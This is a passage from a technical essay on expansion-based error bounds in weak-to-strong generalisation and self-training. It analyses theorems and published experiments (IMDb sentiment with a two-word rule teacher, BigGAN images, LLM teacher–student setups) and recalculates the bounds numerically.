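The second term is larger than necessary. The early growth is geometric, so log(1/p₀)/ε rounds are enough for it. For p₀ = 1%, this reduces a factor of 100 to about 4.6.

The final error can be made as small as desired, and the bound contains no α because α is zero from the start. The initial confident examples must all be positive, and each classifier must learn from positive examples without ever being confident about a negative one. The two-word rule does not meet these conditions. Practical methods approximate them by keeping only labels above a confidence threshold, but Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, warn that a model's confidence can be biased when it is trained on few labelled examples.

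Wei and colleagues regard their own expansion condition as conceptually equivalent to this one, with an example and a random neighbour as the two views, but they object that the earlier analysis does not rigorously account for errors that spread. Balcan and colleagues analyse that case only heuristically, supposing that the two views disagree on a small fraction of examples. Confident wrong labels then expand in the same way as correct ones. At first, coverage of the positives grows exponentially while the purity of the confident set falls only linearly, but purity drops quickly once coverage nears its limit. In their simulations with noise rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, accuracy rose over the rounds on positive examples and fell on negative ones. With imperfect labels, the number of rounds therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

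## What inconsistency, small sets and finite data add

The bounds based on expansion out of and into the teacher's mistakes assumed a fully robust student, transformations that never change a true label, and unlimited data. Real students and datasets fall short of all three assumptions. The published theorems allow for these shortfalls, each of which either adds a term to the bound or narrows the range of students the bound covers.

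### Transformations that change the true label

With its term in the separation failure μ restored, Theorem 4.3 of Wei and colleagues is

e ≤ 2α/(k − 1) + 2kμ/(k − 1).

The second term arises because even the perfect student can be non-robust. If a transformation turns a positive review into a negative one, the perfect student has to label the two differently, so its non-robust mass ρ can be as high as μ. The training objective adds a penalty of 2k/(k − 1) times ρ, and the trained student only has to score as well as the perfect one. In the worst case, the trained student's errors add as much to its score as this penalty adds to the perfect student's.

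The multiplier lies between 2 and 3 whenever k exceeds 3. The theorem certifies correction only if

μ < (k − 3)α/(2k),

which is 0.033 for α = 0.1 and k = 9. A better teacher does not always leave more room. If k sits at its cap of 1/α, the limit is α(1 − 3α)/2, which peaks at 1/24 when α is one sixth. A worse teacher pushes k towards 3, and a much better one leaves little error to improve on. So once more than about 4.2% of examples have a transformation that crosses a class boundary, Theorem 4.3 cannot certify correction for any teacher.

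That limit is strict, because one bad transformation out of thousands is enough for an example to count towards μ. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* notes that its analysis also works in a representation space, where distance is the difference between two examples' internal features. Measuring closeness this way helps meet the limit if the classes lie further apart in that space than in the raw data.

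The bounds of Lang and colleagues have no μ. In their experiment, they keep neighbours within one true class by discarding paraphrases that a classifier trained on true labels assigns to the other class. That classifier is wrong on 10.6% of test reviews, so some cross-class neighbours may remain. A correct student would give such neighbours different labels, and the separation failure would then reappear as part of ρ.

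### Students that contradict themselves

In the bad-to-good bounds, expansion limits only the surviving errors at which the student is robust. Any others have mass at most ρ. If sets of up to a share q of the bad points need not expand, then u ≤ qα + ρ, and the identity e = D − α + 2u gives

e ≤ D − α + 2qα + 2ρ.

This is Theorem A.2 of Wei and colleagues in the notation used here. The factor of 2 on ρ is the same 2 that multiplies u in the identity. In Lemma 4.2 the factor on ρ is slightly larger, 2k/(k − 1), because non-robust examples also count toward the theorem's limit on disagreement. Meeting that limit requires a larger q, which adds 2ρ/(k − 1) to the bound.

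At k = 5 the multiplier is 2.5, so even a small ρ can void the certificate. A student with D = 0.23 and α = 0.2 has a bound of 0.145 if it is fully robust, but it loses the certificate once ρ reaches 0.022.

Inconsistency can also explain how the student in the first table could come from a class with k = 5. The earlier constraint m ≥ (k − 1)u − kρ implies that the student would have to be inconsistent on at least 3.4% of the class.

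Good-to-bad expansion is more forgiving. A good point that the student gets right may fail to pass its answer on if the student is non-robust there. Losing a mass ρ of these points removes cαρ/(1 − α) guaranteed corrections, or 0.19ρ for α = 0.2 and c = 0.75. With D fixed, fewer corrections mean more new errors, so still fewer good points are right, and the effect feeds back on itself. The total multiplier in Theorem B.1 of Lang and colleagues is

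2cα/(1 − α − cα),

which is 0.46 in this example. The simpler Theorem 4.1 uses 2α/(1 − 2α), the value for c = 1.

| Teacher error α | Theorem A.2 | Theorem 4.1 | Theorem B.1, c = 0.75 | Theorem B.1, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Lang and colleagues compare the multipliers in the second and third columns and conclude that theirs is better for α below 1/3. Their result is stronger than this comparison suggests, because the exact multiplier reaches 2 only at α = 1/(1 + 2c), which is 0.4 for c = 0.75. When c is at most 0.5, the multiplier stays below 2 for every teacher that is right more often than wrong.

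With c = 0.75, the certificate holds up to ρ = 0.07 for a student with D = 0.23, and up to ρ = 0.23 for the student in the first table, which has D = 0.18. The proof uses consistency only at good points that the student gets right, so ρ could be defined to exclude all other examples.

Whether training for strict robustness helps is less clear. Wei and colleagues tested virtual adversarial training, which penalises the student when a small, deliberately chosen perturbation changes its output. They used six pairs of image datasets, with a teacher trained on one dataset labelling the other. Adding the training raised accuracy on all six pairs, by 0.3 to 19.1 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run, and they used the validation set both to tune the learning rate and to choose when to stop training. Lang and colleagues cite other work that found adversarial training to be of fairly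 limited value for weak supervision, and students often beat their teachers without it.

### Consistency on average

Strict robustness is a demanding condition for a language model. Suppose every review has 100 paraphrases and the student changes its answer on two of them. Its answer stays the same on 98% of paraphrases, but it is non-robust at every review, so ρ = 1 and none of the bounds so far gives a useful guarantee.

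The looser definition tolerates disagreement with up to a fraction η of an example's neighbours. With η = 0.1, this student has ρ = 0. Lang and colleagues connect the definition to a quantity that is easier to measure, the probability γ that an example and a random neighbour get different answers. By Markov's inequality,

ρ ≤ γ/η,

because if more than a share γ/η of examples each disagreed with more than a fraction η of their neighbours, the average would exceed γ. Sampling a few paraphrases per review is enough to estimate γ. No amount of sampling can establish strict robustness, since the next paraphrase might be the one that flips the answer.

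For γ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, ρ may be as large as 0.2, which adds 0.09 to the bound when α = 0.2 and c = 0.75. For the student in the first table, the bound rises from 0.094 to 0.186, barely below the teacher's error. Theorem 4.1's bound would rise by 0.13, from 0.155 to 0.285, and would no longer guarantee that the student improves on the teacher. Counting the examples that exceed the tolerance would often give a smaller ρ than inferring their number from γ.

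A larger η makes γ/η smaller, but it also weakens expansion, because a student that may ignore a tenth of each example's neighbours might ignore exactly the neighbours that matter. Lang and colleagues therefore replace expansion with robust expansion. Every two neighbours are joined by an edge whose weight is the product of their probabilities. For a set U of good points, robust expansion requires that every set V receiving at least a share 1 − η of U's edge weight contain a share of the bad points more than c times U's share of the good points. When η = 0, this is ordinary expansion.

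The definition works because, if a student is η-robust throughout U, its predictions on U agree with its predictions on neighbouring points along at least 1 − η of the edge weight. The neighbours where the predictions agree form one such V, so they include enough bad points for the earlier argument to hold.

How quickly c falls can be worked out for a simple case that is not in the paper. Let every review in the class be a neighbour of every other, with α = 0.2. A student that copies the teacher then disagrees with itself on a fifth of each good review's neighbours, namely the bad ones. With η = 0.2, it would count as robust at every good review, and no bound could rule it out. The robust constant in this class is

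c = 1 − η/α,

which starts at 1 and reaches zero at η = α. For a student with D = 0.2 and γ = 0.005, Theorem B.1 gives the following bounds.

| η | Robust constant c | Largest ρ | Bound on e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.338 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.197 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.163 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.243 |

The best tolerance η is near 0.04, and the bound does not certify correction at much smaller or much larger values. If γ exceeds about 0.008, no choice of η certifies correction for this D. Even the best bound is very loose, at about 65 times the actual error for a student with γ = 0.005 and D = 0.2. Two random reviews from the class get different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so this student is wrong on only about 0.25% of the class.

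The earlier example, with c = 0.75 at η = 0.1, therefore needs unusual data. If the edges to bad reviews are evenly spread, at least 40% of the good reviews' edge weight must go to bad reviews, which is twice the bad reviews' share of the class. A teacher that often abstains makes this harder, because neighbours without a weak label also take up edge weight.

Lang and colleagues leave ρ out when they calculate bounds for their experiments, effectively setting it to zero. The cell-nuclei paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model*, keeps ρ in its formula and uses the strict definition of robustness.

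### Sets too small to expand

The size threshold q raises the error bound by very different amounts in the two directions. In Theorem A.2, where the exempt sets consist of bad points, q adds 2qα to the bound. If 10 of the 200 bad reviews have no good neighbours, q has to be at least 0.05, which adds at least 0.02.

In Theorem B.1, where they consist of good points, q matters only through the theorem's condition. With inconsistency included, disagreements and non-robust examples may together have mass at most

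1 − q − α.

With D = 0.18, ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.2, the condition allows q up to 0.42, even if the disagreements and the non-robust examples do not overlap. Raising q can never lower c, so it makes sense to take the largest q allowed.

Suppose 40 of the 800 good reviews have no bad neighbours, while the other 760 all have the same 150 bad neighbours. At q = 0, the constant c is zero because the 40 reviews form a set with no bad neighbours. At q = 0.05, every set that must expand contains at least one of the 760, so c returns to 0.75. The student's bound is then the same as if the 40 reviews also had those 150 neighbours.

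Inconsistency narrows the range of usable thresholds. If Markov's inequality only gives ρ ≤ 0.5, a student with D = 0.2 can use a threshold of at most 0.1.

### From a sample to the population

D, ρ and α have so far been exact population values. In practice they are estimates, and the slope of the bound multiplies any error in D. The slope is (k + 1)/(k − 1) in Lemma 4.2 and

(1 − α + cα)/(1 − α − cα)

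in Theorem B.1. These are 1.5 for k = 5, and 1.46 for α = 0.2 and c = 0.75.

When D is measured on fresh examples after the student is trained, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, bounds the measurement error. With 1,000 examples of the class, the true D exceeds the measured D by more than 0.039 at most 5% of the time. Allowing for this error adds 0.057 to the bound in Theorem B.1. With 10,000 examples, it adds 0.018.

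Errors in α can have a larger effect. An overestimate makes the bound too low, so a cautious user enters the low end of the plausible range. Suppose 400 truly positive reviews give an estimate of 0.2. The same inequality puts the low end at 0.139, which raises the bound for the student with D = 0.18 from 0.094 to 0.131 and reduces the certified share from 53% to 5%.

Measuring D on the training examples brings in another problem, because training chose the student to fit those very labels. Wei and colleagues handle this with a bound that holds for all networks of a given form at once. It relies on the all-layer margin, the smallest combined perturbation of the network's layers that changes its answer away from a given label, with each perturbation measured relative to the size of the layer's input. The margin is zero if the network does not give that label in the first place. For n training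 examples, hidden layers of width at most w, weight matrices W_i and any margin level t > 0, the bound is roughly

D ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most t) + √w · Σ‖W_i‖ / (t√n),

up to constants, logarithms and a smaller term that depends on the number of layers and the allowed probability of failure. The norm ‖W_i‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

A higher t shrinks the second term but leaves more training examples with margins below t. To bound ρ in the same way, Wei and colleagues take the lowest margin over all of an example's transformations, with the student's own answer as the label. They then substitute both bounds into Lemma 4.2, keeping its weights on D and ρ, to get their finite-sample guarantee.

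The guarantee's main achievement is that the data requirement grows polynomially with the network's size and inverse margin. Earlier methods that used unlabelled data by reconstructing its distribution needed a number of examples exponential in the dimension. The guarantee is much less useful for calculating numerical bounds. For a network with four layers of width 1,000, each with a weight norm of 30, and a generous margin of t = 1, setting the hidden constants and logarithms to 1 gives a requirement of about 14 million examples to bring the second term down to 1. Reaching 0.05 takes nearly 6 billion, while a held-out set of only 10,000 examples gives a tighter estimate of the error.

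The margin is still useful as a training target. In the experiments on six dataset pairs, Wei and colleagues also trained the student to have a large all-layer margin under perturbations, and accuracy rose by a further 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

Lang and colleagues prove no finite-sample bound for the student. They argue that this step is almost independent of the rest, because any standard result about estimating D can be applied once a theorem links D to e on the population. *DC-W2S* (2026), a later paper on models that grade steps of biological reasoning, examines whether checking neighbourhoods makes learning from a finite sample harder. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For a class of models that are already robust at every point, it finds that training against the worst neighbour adds nothing to this complexity. The usual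 error from learning on a finite sample remains, as do the multipliers on D and ρ.

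## The bounds evaluated on real data

The earlier examples used invented counts for a thousand reviews, but Lang and colleagues measured the same quantities on real film reviews, separately for truly negative and truly positive ones. Their Theorem B.1, the bound from good-to-bad expansion, guarantees that the student improved on its teacher for negative reviews but gives no such guarantee for positive ones. The measured errors roughly match this pattern, although the inputs to the bound involve several approximations.

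### The film-review experiment

The reviews come from IMDb, a dataset of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The teacher is the rule that counts the words "incredible" and "horrible". It labels 6% of the reviews, or about 1,500 in the training set, and abstains on the rest. Of the reviews it labels, it gets 89.5% of the negative ones and 67.1% of the positive ones right.

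The students are linear classifiers on SentenceBERT's 768 features. Lang and colleagues trained five of them, each on a random 80% of the labelled reviews, and used the remaining 20% to decide when to stop training. They used the weak labels for this decision too, because the common practice of stopping on true labels gives students a large advantage. They did not tune the learning rate or the weight decay.

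A classifier that sees only word counts matched the rule's accuracy on the labelled test reviews, with 89.5% on the negative reviews and 67.1% on the positive ones. The same kind of classifier reaches 84.9% on the whole test set when trained on true labels, so sentiment can be learned from word counts, but fitting the weak labels did not require it. The SentenceBERT students averaged 95.5% on the negative reviews and 69.1% on the positive ones.

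The next table combines the published measurements with bounds recalculated from them. The non-robust mass ρ is zero throughout, as in the paper.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Good-to-bad constant c_gb | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Largest D in five runs | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Triangle inequality | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Theorem 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.374 |
| Theorem B.1 | 0.050 | 0.374 |
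| Student error, reported worst run | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Student error, mean | 0.045 | 0.309 |

For negative reviews, the bound from Theorem B.1 is less than half the teacher's error. For positive reviews, it is below 50% and far below the triangle-inequality bound, but it exceeds the teacher's error, so it does not guarantee that the student improves on the teacher. The worst student made more errors than the teacher on these reviews. The average student made slightly fewer, 30.9% against 32.9%, though the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 percentage points.

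The correction threshold derived earlier requires D to be below 0.169 for the negative reviews and below 0.264 for the positive ones. The positive reviews have a D of 0.29, less than three percentage points above their limit. At that D, a constant above 0.56 would have been enough to certify correction.

The simpler Theorem 4.1 still certifies correction on the negative reviews, but its bound is almost twice as high. On the positive reviews the two bounds agree, because D is almost exactly at the value where the simplification does not loosen the bound. That value is also the limit of Theorem 4.1, which requires disagreements and non-robust reviews together to make up at most 29.05% of the class. D is 29%, so the theorem would no longer apply if another 0.1% of the class were non-robust.

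If the reported D and error come from the same run, the identity e = D − α + 2u can be used to separate the students' surviving errors from their new ones. Surviving errors then have mass 0.015 and new errors 0.025 on negative reviews, compared with 0.195 and 0.155 on positive reviews. The student on positive reviews corrected about 41% of the teacher's mistakes but made slightly more new errors than corrections.

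Lang and colleagues give 0.04 as the worst error on negative reviews, but this can't be the worst, because their more detailed results have a mean error of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs. With that spread, the worst run must have an error of at least 5.1%, and about 6% would be typical. The bound is 0.054 if α is 0.105, the value before rounding, so the worst student may have exceeded it. This would not contradict the theorem, since a student with some non-robust mass has a higher bound.

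### Bad-to-good expansion on the same reviews

Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the other direction. Theorem C.2, their version of Wei and colleagues' result, requires this expansion and applies only if c_bg exceeds α/(1 − α).

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured c_bg | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Required c_bg | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The theorem therefore does not apply to the positive reviews. For fully robust students, the disagreement D is enough to show this, because its largest value in any run, 0.29, was below the teacher's error of 0.33.

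For the negative reviews, the theorem applies with b = 1.38 good neighbours per bad one. Choosing the size threshold to fit D, as described earlier, gives a bound of (0.12 − 0.11) × 2.38/0.38, or about 0.06. This bound, which Lang and colleagues don't calculate, is close to the one from Theorem B.1.

The calculation multiplies a difference of 0.01 by more than six, so the result is very sensitive to rounding in the inputs. Values of D, α and c_bg consistent with the published digits give bounds between 0.05 and 0.12, and the upper end exceeds the teacher's error. For Theorem B.1, the bounds range from 0.047 to 0.060, which certifies correction across the whole range.

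### Where the measured constants come from

To estimate c_gb, Lang and colleagues generated a good neighbour for each bad review. A paraphrase model first rewrote the review without either trigger word, and GPT-4 then reworded a sentence of the paraphrase to include the correct word. This process produced the good neighbour containing "horrible" for the review about "an incredible burden".

For each student, the estimate is the share of bad reviews whose rewritten version is a good review that the student gets right, divided by the share of all good reviews that the student gets right. The reported constant is the lowest of these ratios among the five students.

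This procedure makes it less surprising that the bounds are close to the errors. The student gets about 97% of the good negative reviews right, by the split above, so a ratio of 0.848 means it gets about 82% of the rewritten bad ones right, compared with about 86% of the original bad ones. For positive reviews, it gets 38% of the rewritten bad ones right and 41% of the originals. The constant is therefore close to a direct measurement of how often the student corrects its teacher. A constant estimated from earlier students, or from the data alone, would be a harder test of the theorem.

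The estimate also comes from only five students. Checking expansion exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Lang and colleagues use the trained students as a rough search for the worst set. Any two of them share at least three quarters of their training data, and some other linear classifier could easily have a lower ratio. The figure of 0.848 is therefore too optimistic as an estimate for all linear classifiers. This doesn't affect the bound for the five students, because the proof of Theorem B.1 requires only the expansion of each student's own set.

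The search for neighbours has the opposite bias because it uses only one paraphrase of each bad review. If the student gets that paraphrase wrong, the review counts as having no neighbour among the student's right answers, even though another paraphrase might have been one. For the same student, trying more paraphrases could only raise the estimate.

The screening of paraphrases may account for some of the measured advantage of good-to-bad expansion over bad-to-good expansion. The classifier that rejected cross-class paraphrases was trained on true labels but used the same SentenceBERT features as the students, so it probably rejected many paraphrases that the students would also have got wrong. Removing these paraphrases raises the estimate of c_gb and lowers the estimate of c_bg, whose numerator counts paraphrases that the student gets wrong.

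The rewritten review is also a paraphrase of a paraphrase, while the theorem relies on direct neighbours. Treating it as a direct neighbour widens the neighbourhood, and the student then has to be consistent over all of it. Adding "horrible" to a negative review probably makes it easier to classify, so a student could get the rewritten version right and the original wrong, an inconsistency that the calculation sets to zero.

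For the negative reviews, each percentage point of ρ adds about 0.23 points to the bound, so the certificate holds until roughly a quarter of the reviews are non-robust. Under the strict definition of robustness, the share could easily be that high. The looser definition requires the robust expansion constant, but Lang and colleagues measured only the ordinary one.

The samples are also small. The rule labels about 1,000 negative and 500 positive test reviews, of which roughly 105 and 165 are bad. If the whole test set went into the estimates, the standard error of c_gb is about 0.04 for the negative reviews and 0.05 for the positive ones. Lowering c_gb for the negative reviews by two standard errors raises the bound from 0.050 to 0.067, and the certificate still holds. For the positive reviews, certifying correction would have required a c_gb of 0.56, which is only 1.3 standard errors above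 the measured 0.497, so the certificate could be missing by chance.

### How much data a guaranteed check would need

Lang and colleagues also prove that a finite sample can, in principle, reveal the expansion of a whole class of students. Their Theorem D.1 limits how far the measured constant ĉ can exceed the population constant c for any set in the class. Let n_A be the number of examples that supply the numerator, here bad reviews, and n_B the number that supply the denominator, here good ones. Every set must have a share of at least q̄ of the good reviews. With probability at least 1 − δ,

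ĉ − c ≤ 4(4 + √β) · √( [d · log(2e(n_A + n_B)/d) + log(8/δ)] / (n_A · q̄²) ),

where β = n_B q̄/n_A and the e inside the logarithm is the base of natural logarithms. The number d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the sets, meaning the largest number of examples from which they can pick out every possible subset.

For linear classifiers on 768 features, d is 769, because the paper shows that the sets of a student's mistakes are no more complex than the class of students. The theorems, however, apply to sets of mistakes or right answers at which the student is also robust, and that extra condition could make d larger.

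The proof divides the right-hand side by √β, but the stated theorem omits this factor, so the stated form is valid only when β is at least 1. For sets that hold at least half of the good reviews (q̄ = 0.5), this condition requires at least two good reviews for every bad one in the sample.

With that ratio and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing ĉ to within 0.1 requires about 2.2 billion bad reviews and 4.3 billion good ones. The formula as stated, which uses equal sample sizes, gives about 1.9 billion of each. IMDb has 50,000 reviews, and the rule labels about 3,000 of them.

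The theorem requires this many reviews mostly because it covers every linear classifier at once. For five students fixed in advance, a lemma from the same proof requires about 26,000 bad reviews, still far more than the dataset contains. The theorem establishes that expansion is statistically testable, but with the published constants it gives no usable guarantee. It also assumes that someone can find the worst set in the sample, an intractable search that the five students were used to avoid.

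### A test with generated images

Wei and colleagues used images to test expansion out of the teacher's mistakes. Because expansion is a property of the population, they searched among the images that BigGAN, an image-generating network, can produce.

The teacher was a classifier trained on 1,000 generated images from each of ten broad categories, such as dogs, trucks and fungi. It misclassified 6.26% of validation images. A search then started from each of 2,000 new images and adjusted the generator's input step by step to find a similar image that the teacher misclassifies. For 20% of the images, the search ended within a distance of 19.765. The neighbourhood of the teacher's mistakes at that distance therefore contains about a fifth of the population, which gives a growth factor of 0.2/0.0626, or 3.2.

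The factor is slightly above 3, the minimum for Theorem 4.3 to be useful. If every smaller set grew by the same factor in every class, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 0.057, compared with the teacher's 0.063. This small guaranteed improvement would disappear if more than 0.2% of images had a transformation that crosses a class boundary.

Wei and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's labels for 10,000 further images per category, with a penalty for inconsistent answers. Its error fell to 4.31%, almost a third below the teacher's. The theorem would have guaranteed an error of at most about 9%.

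The experiment measured the expansion of only one set, all the teacher's mistakes together, while the theorem requires expansion for every small set within each class. A cluster of mistakes with no correctly labelled neighbours would not show up in that measurement.

The distance of 19.765 is also larger than the paper's description suggests. Wei and colleagues equate it with an average change of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but that number matches the squared distance divided by the number of pixels (128 × 128). The root-mean-square change in each colour value is about 0.09. Whether the altered images should count as neighbours of the originals depends more on how similar they look, and Wei and colleagues found them visually very similar.

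They also checked whether self-training corrected the misclassified images found by the search. Among the images that had moved more than slightly from their starting image, the student classified 67.27% correctly, and it did better on those closer to their starting point. This fits the idea that right answers spread to nearby mistakes. However, the images were chosen because the teacher misclassified them, so a different network might get many of them right anyway. Comparing the student with a second network trained on the original true labels would have helped separate the two explanations.

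### Easy and hard patterns in language-model data

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that the student's improvement comes from examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard pattern. They assume that both models can use the easy pattern but only the student can learn the hard one. The teacher usually labels these examples correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from those labels. The student can then classify examples that contain only the hard pattern, on which the teacher is unreliable.

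Their theorem applies good-to-bad expansion between two of these groups. The set that expands consists of correctly labelled examples with both patterns, and its neighbours are wrongly labelled examples with only the hard pattern. For a fully robust student, the error on the hard-only examples of one class satisfies

e ≤ D + α − 2cαg,

where D and α also refer to the hard-only examples, and g is the share of correctly labelled examples with both patterns on which the student agrees with the teacher. This is Corollary B.1 with a measured g in place of the adjustable number Δ. Their proof also contains the correct division in the step where Lang and colleagues multiply by mistake.

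In the main experiment, a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled data from 19 datasets for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Training changed only a linear layer on top of the larger model's features. A second experiment used nine tasks from WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision, with a small neural network as the student.

Shin and colleagues could not observe the patterns directly, so they estimated which ones each example had. They classified examples on which the teacher had low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they classified those whose features most resembled the hard-only examples as having both patterns. They then varied the share of these overlapping examples in the training data from 0 to 100%.

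The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap. When overlap was low or was not detected reliably, the student could do worse than its teacher. With moderate overlap, it matched the teacher or did slightly better, and with high overlap it came close to a student trained on true labels.

These results support the account of how students improve, but they do not test the bound. The constant c compares shares within the two groups, so changing the proportions of the groups does not affect it. The change instead affects how well the student learns, which enters the bound through D and g. Raising the share of overlapping examples also removes hard-only ones, where the teacher's labels are worst, so some of the gain may come from cleaner training labels rather than from anything that spreads between neighbours.

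### Evaluations since 2024

Few papers evaluate expansion bounds numerically. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* applies the formula of Lang and colleagues to outlining cell nuclei in brain images. It reports a bound of 0.32 and an observed error of 0.17, and describes the two as reasonably close, though the bound is nearly twice the observed error. The bound guarantees that the student improves on its teacher only if the teacher's error is above 0.32, while the student's observed error is an improvement on any teacher error above 0.17.

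Other recent papers use expansion as an assumption or an explanation. *COSMOS* lists it among the conditions that make learning from pseudolabels provably effective. The paper's printed definition of expansion limits the share of a set that belongs to a class, whereas Wei and colleagues limit the share of the class that lies in the set. A constant measured with the printed definition therefore could not be used in Theorem 4.3. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes how a locally consistent student can refine its labels using high-confidence neighbours.

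No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to calculate an expansion bound for a large language model trained on a weaker model's labels. The calculation would need an estimate of c for the model's own right answers, a measure of the model's consistency over paraphrases, and true labels for measuring D and α within each class.

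## Bounds for examples the teacher left unlabelled

The film-review bounds above cover only the 6% of reviews that the two-word rule labelled. The rule abstained on the other 94%, so the student never trained on them, and they have no weak labels to compare with the student's answers.

A low D on the labelled reviews does not limit the error on the unlabelled ones. The word-count classifier of Lang and colleagues matched the rule on labelled reviews but classified every unlabelled review as negative, and its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The SentenceBERT students correctly classified 85.8% of the unlabelled negative reviews and 74.9% of the unlabelled positive ones. Their overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

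Students can also do well on unlabelled examples without correcting the teacher's errors on labelled ones. On positive reviews, the students barely improved on the rule where it gave a label, but they correctly classified three quarters of the reviews it left unlabelled. A language model used as a teacher also leaves some examples unlabelled if its users keep only its high-confidence labels.

### Counting abstentions as errors

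The simplest approach is to treat a missing label as a wrong one and apply Wei and colleagues' Theorem 4.3, which requires the teacher's error to be below 1/3 in every class. If the teacher labels a share s of a class and gets a share α of those labels wrong, its combined error is 1 − s(1 − α). The theorem therefore requires

s(1 − α) > 2/3.

Even a teacher whose labels are all correct must label more than two thirds of each class (Lang and colleagues, Proposition 3.2). With α = 0.2, the teacher must label more than five sixths. The two-word rule labels about 8% of the negative reviews and 4% of the positive ones, so its combined error is 93% and 97% respectively.

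The theorem gives a weak bound even where it applies. A teacher that labels 90% of a class with α = 0.2 has a combined error of 0.28, which caps the growth factor k at 3.57. The best possible bound on the student's error over the whole class is then about 0.22.

The 2020 theorem by Fu and colleagues gives a looser bound. In the two-word example, it counts every unlabelled review as an error, and 94% of reviews are unlabelled, so the bound is above 0.94.

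### From unlabelled mistakes to labelled ones

Lang and colleagues instead treat the unlabelled points of a class as a separate group with neighbours among the labelled points. For example, removing the trigger word from the review about "an incredible burden" produces an unlabelled neighbour of both the original review, which is a bad point, and the "horrible" version, which is a good point.

If a robust student gets the unlabelled review wrong, it also gets the labelled "horrible" version wrong. Mistakes on unlabelled reviews therefore raise D, even though D counts only labelled reviews.

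Let x be the share of the unlabelled points in a class that the student gets wrong, and let c₁ be the constant for expansion from unlabelled points to good points. For a fully robust student, the neighbours of the unlabelled mistakes include at least a share c₁x of the good points, and the student gets all of these wrong. They have mass c₁(1 − α)x among the labelled points, so D is at least that large and

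x ≤ D / (c₁(1 − α)).

This is Theorem B.3. Suppose the thousand labelled reviews come with 4,000 unlabelled ones of the same class, and c₁ is 0.75. For the student in the first table, with D = 0.18 and α = 0.2, the bound is 0.18/0.6 = 0.30, or 1,200 of the 4,000 unlabelled reviews.

The bound is loose because it allows every disagreement to be a new error, but 150 of this student's 180 disagreements were corrections. The theorem can't use that number because counting corrections requires true labels. However, a second expansion condition can guarantee that some of the disagreements are corrections.

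Let c₂ be the constant for expansion from unlabelled points to bad points. The student gets a share 1 − x of the unlabelled points right, and their neighbours include at least a share c₂(1 − x) of the bad points. A robust student gets those right too, and so disagrees with the teacher on them. Adding both kinds of disagreement gives

D ≥ c₁(1 − α)x + c₂α(1 − x),

and solving for x gives

x ≤ (D − c₂α) / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α).

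This is Theorem B.2 for a fully robust student. If c₂ is also 0.75, the bound for the student in the first table falls from 0.30 to 0.03/0.45, or about 0.07.

The bound is D's position between two values, expressed as a fraction of the distance from the lower to the upper. The lower value, c₂α, is the least disagreement possible for a student that gets every unlabelled point right. The upper value, c₁(1 − α), is the least possible for one that gets every unlabelled point wrong. Both theorems give a bound of 1 when D equals the upper value, and Theorem B.2 gives the smaller bound whenever D is below it.

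The scale requires c₁(1 − α) to be larger than c₂α. Otherwise, wrong answers on unlabelled points could lead to fewer disagreements for the student than right ones, and no fully robust student could satisfy the theorem's conditions.

The main text of the paper presents the special case c₁ = c₂ = c as Theorem 4.2:

x ≤ (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)).

When c = 1, this reduces to the relation for independent views. In that setting, the student has no access to the view that determines whether the teacher labels a point, so its error is the same on labelled and unlabelled points.

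Lang and colleagues relate their conditions to older work on domain adaptation, where a model trains on one set of data and must perform well on another. Some of that work assumes that any candidate model has a similar error rate on both sets. Expansion and robustness suggest why this might hold, because they tie errors in one set to errors in the other.

The share of examples the teacher labels does not appear in any of these bounds. In the version published at NeurIPS, Lang and colleagues explain that it affects the bounds through the constants. A teacher that labels more examples gives each unlabelled point more possible labelled neighbours, which may raise c₁ and c₂, but the extra labels may also be less accurate and raise α.

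### Where the size threshold enters

As before, sets that make up no more than a share q of the unlabelled points need not expand. If the student's mistakes are that small a set, expansion gives no information about them, but x is then at most q. The full bound is therefore the larger of q and the formula above. The student's right answers could also be too small a set to expand, and the theorem rules this out with the condition

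D + ρ < c₁(1 − q − α),

where ρ is now the non-robust mass among the unlabelled points.

A small isolated group can raise the bound by more than its own size. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 unlabelled reviews (5%) are in French and have no labelled neighbours. Suppose also that any group of the other 3,800 reaches the same share of the good reviews, and of the bad ones, as it makes up of the 3,800. Setting q to 0.05 is not enough, because a set slightly larger than the French group can consist almost entirely of French reviews and reach almost none of the good or bad reviews. In the worst case, both constants are about 0.53 at q = 0.1 and 0.79 at q = 0.2.

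For a student with D = α = 0.2, the bound is 0.30 at q = 0.1 and 0.20 at q = 0.2. It is smallest, about 0.15, when q is near 0.15. But a robust student with this D can get only the French reviews wrong, so its error is at most 0.05. The bound is loose because it describes the data with one constant and one threshold. Treating the French reviews as a separate group would give 0.05 directly.

### The bounds on the film reviews

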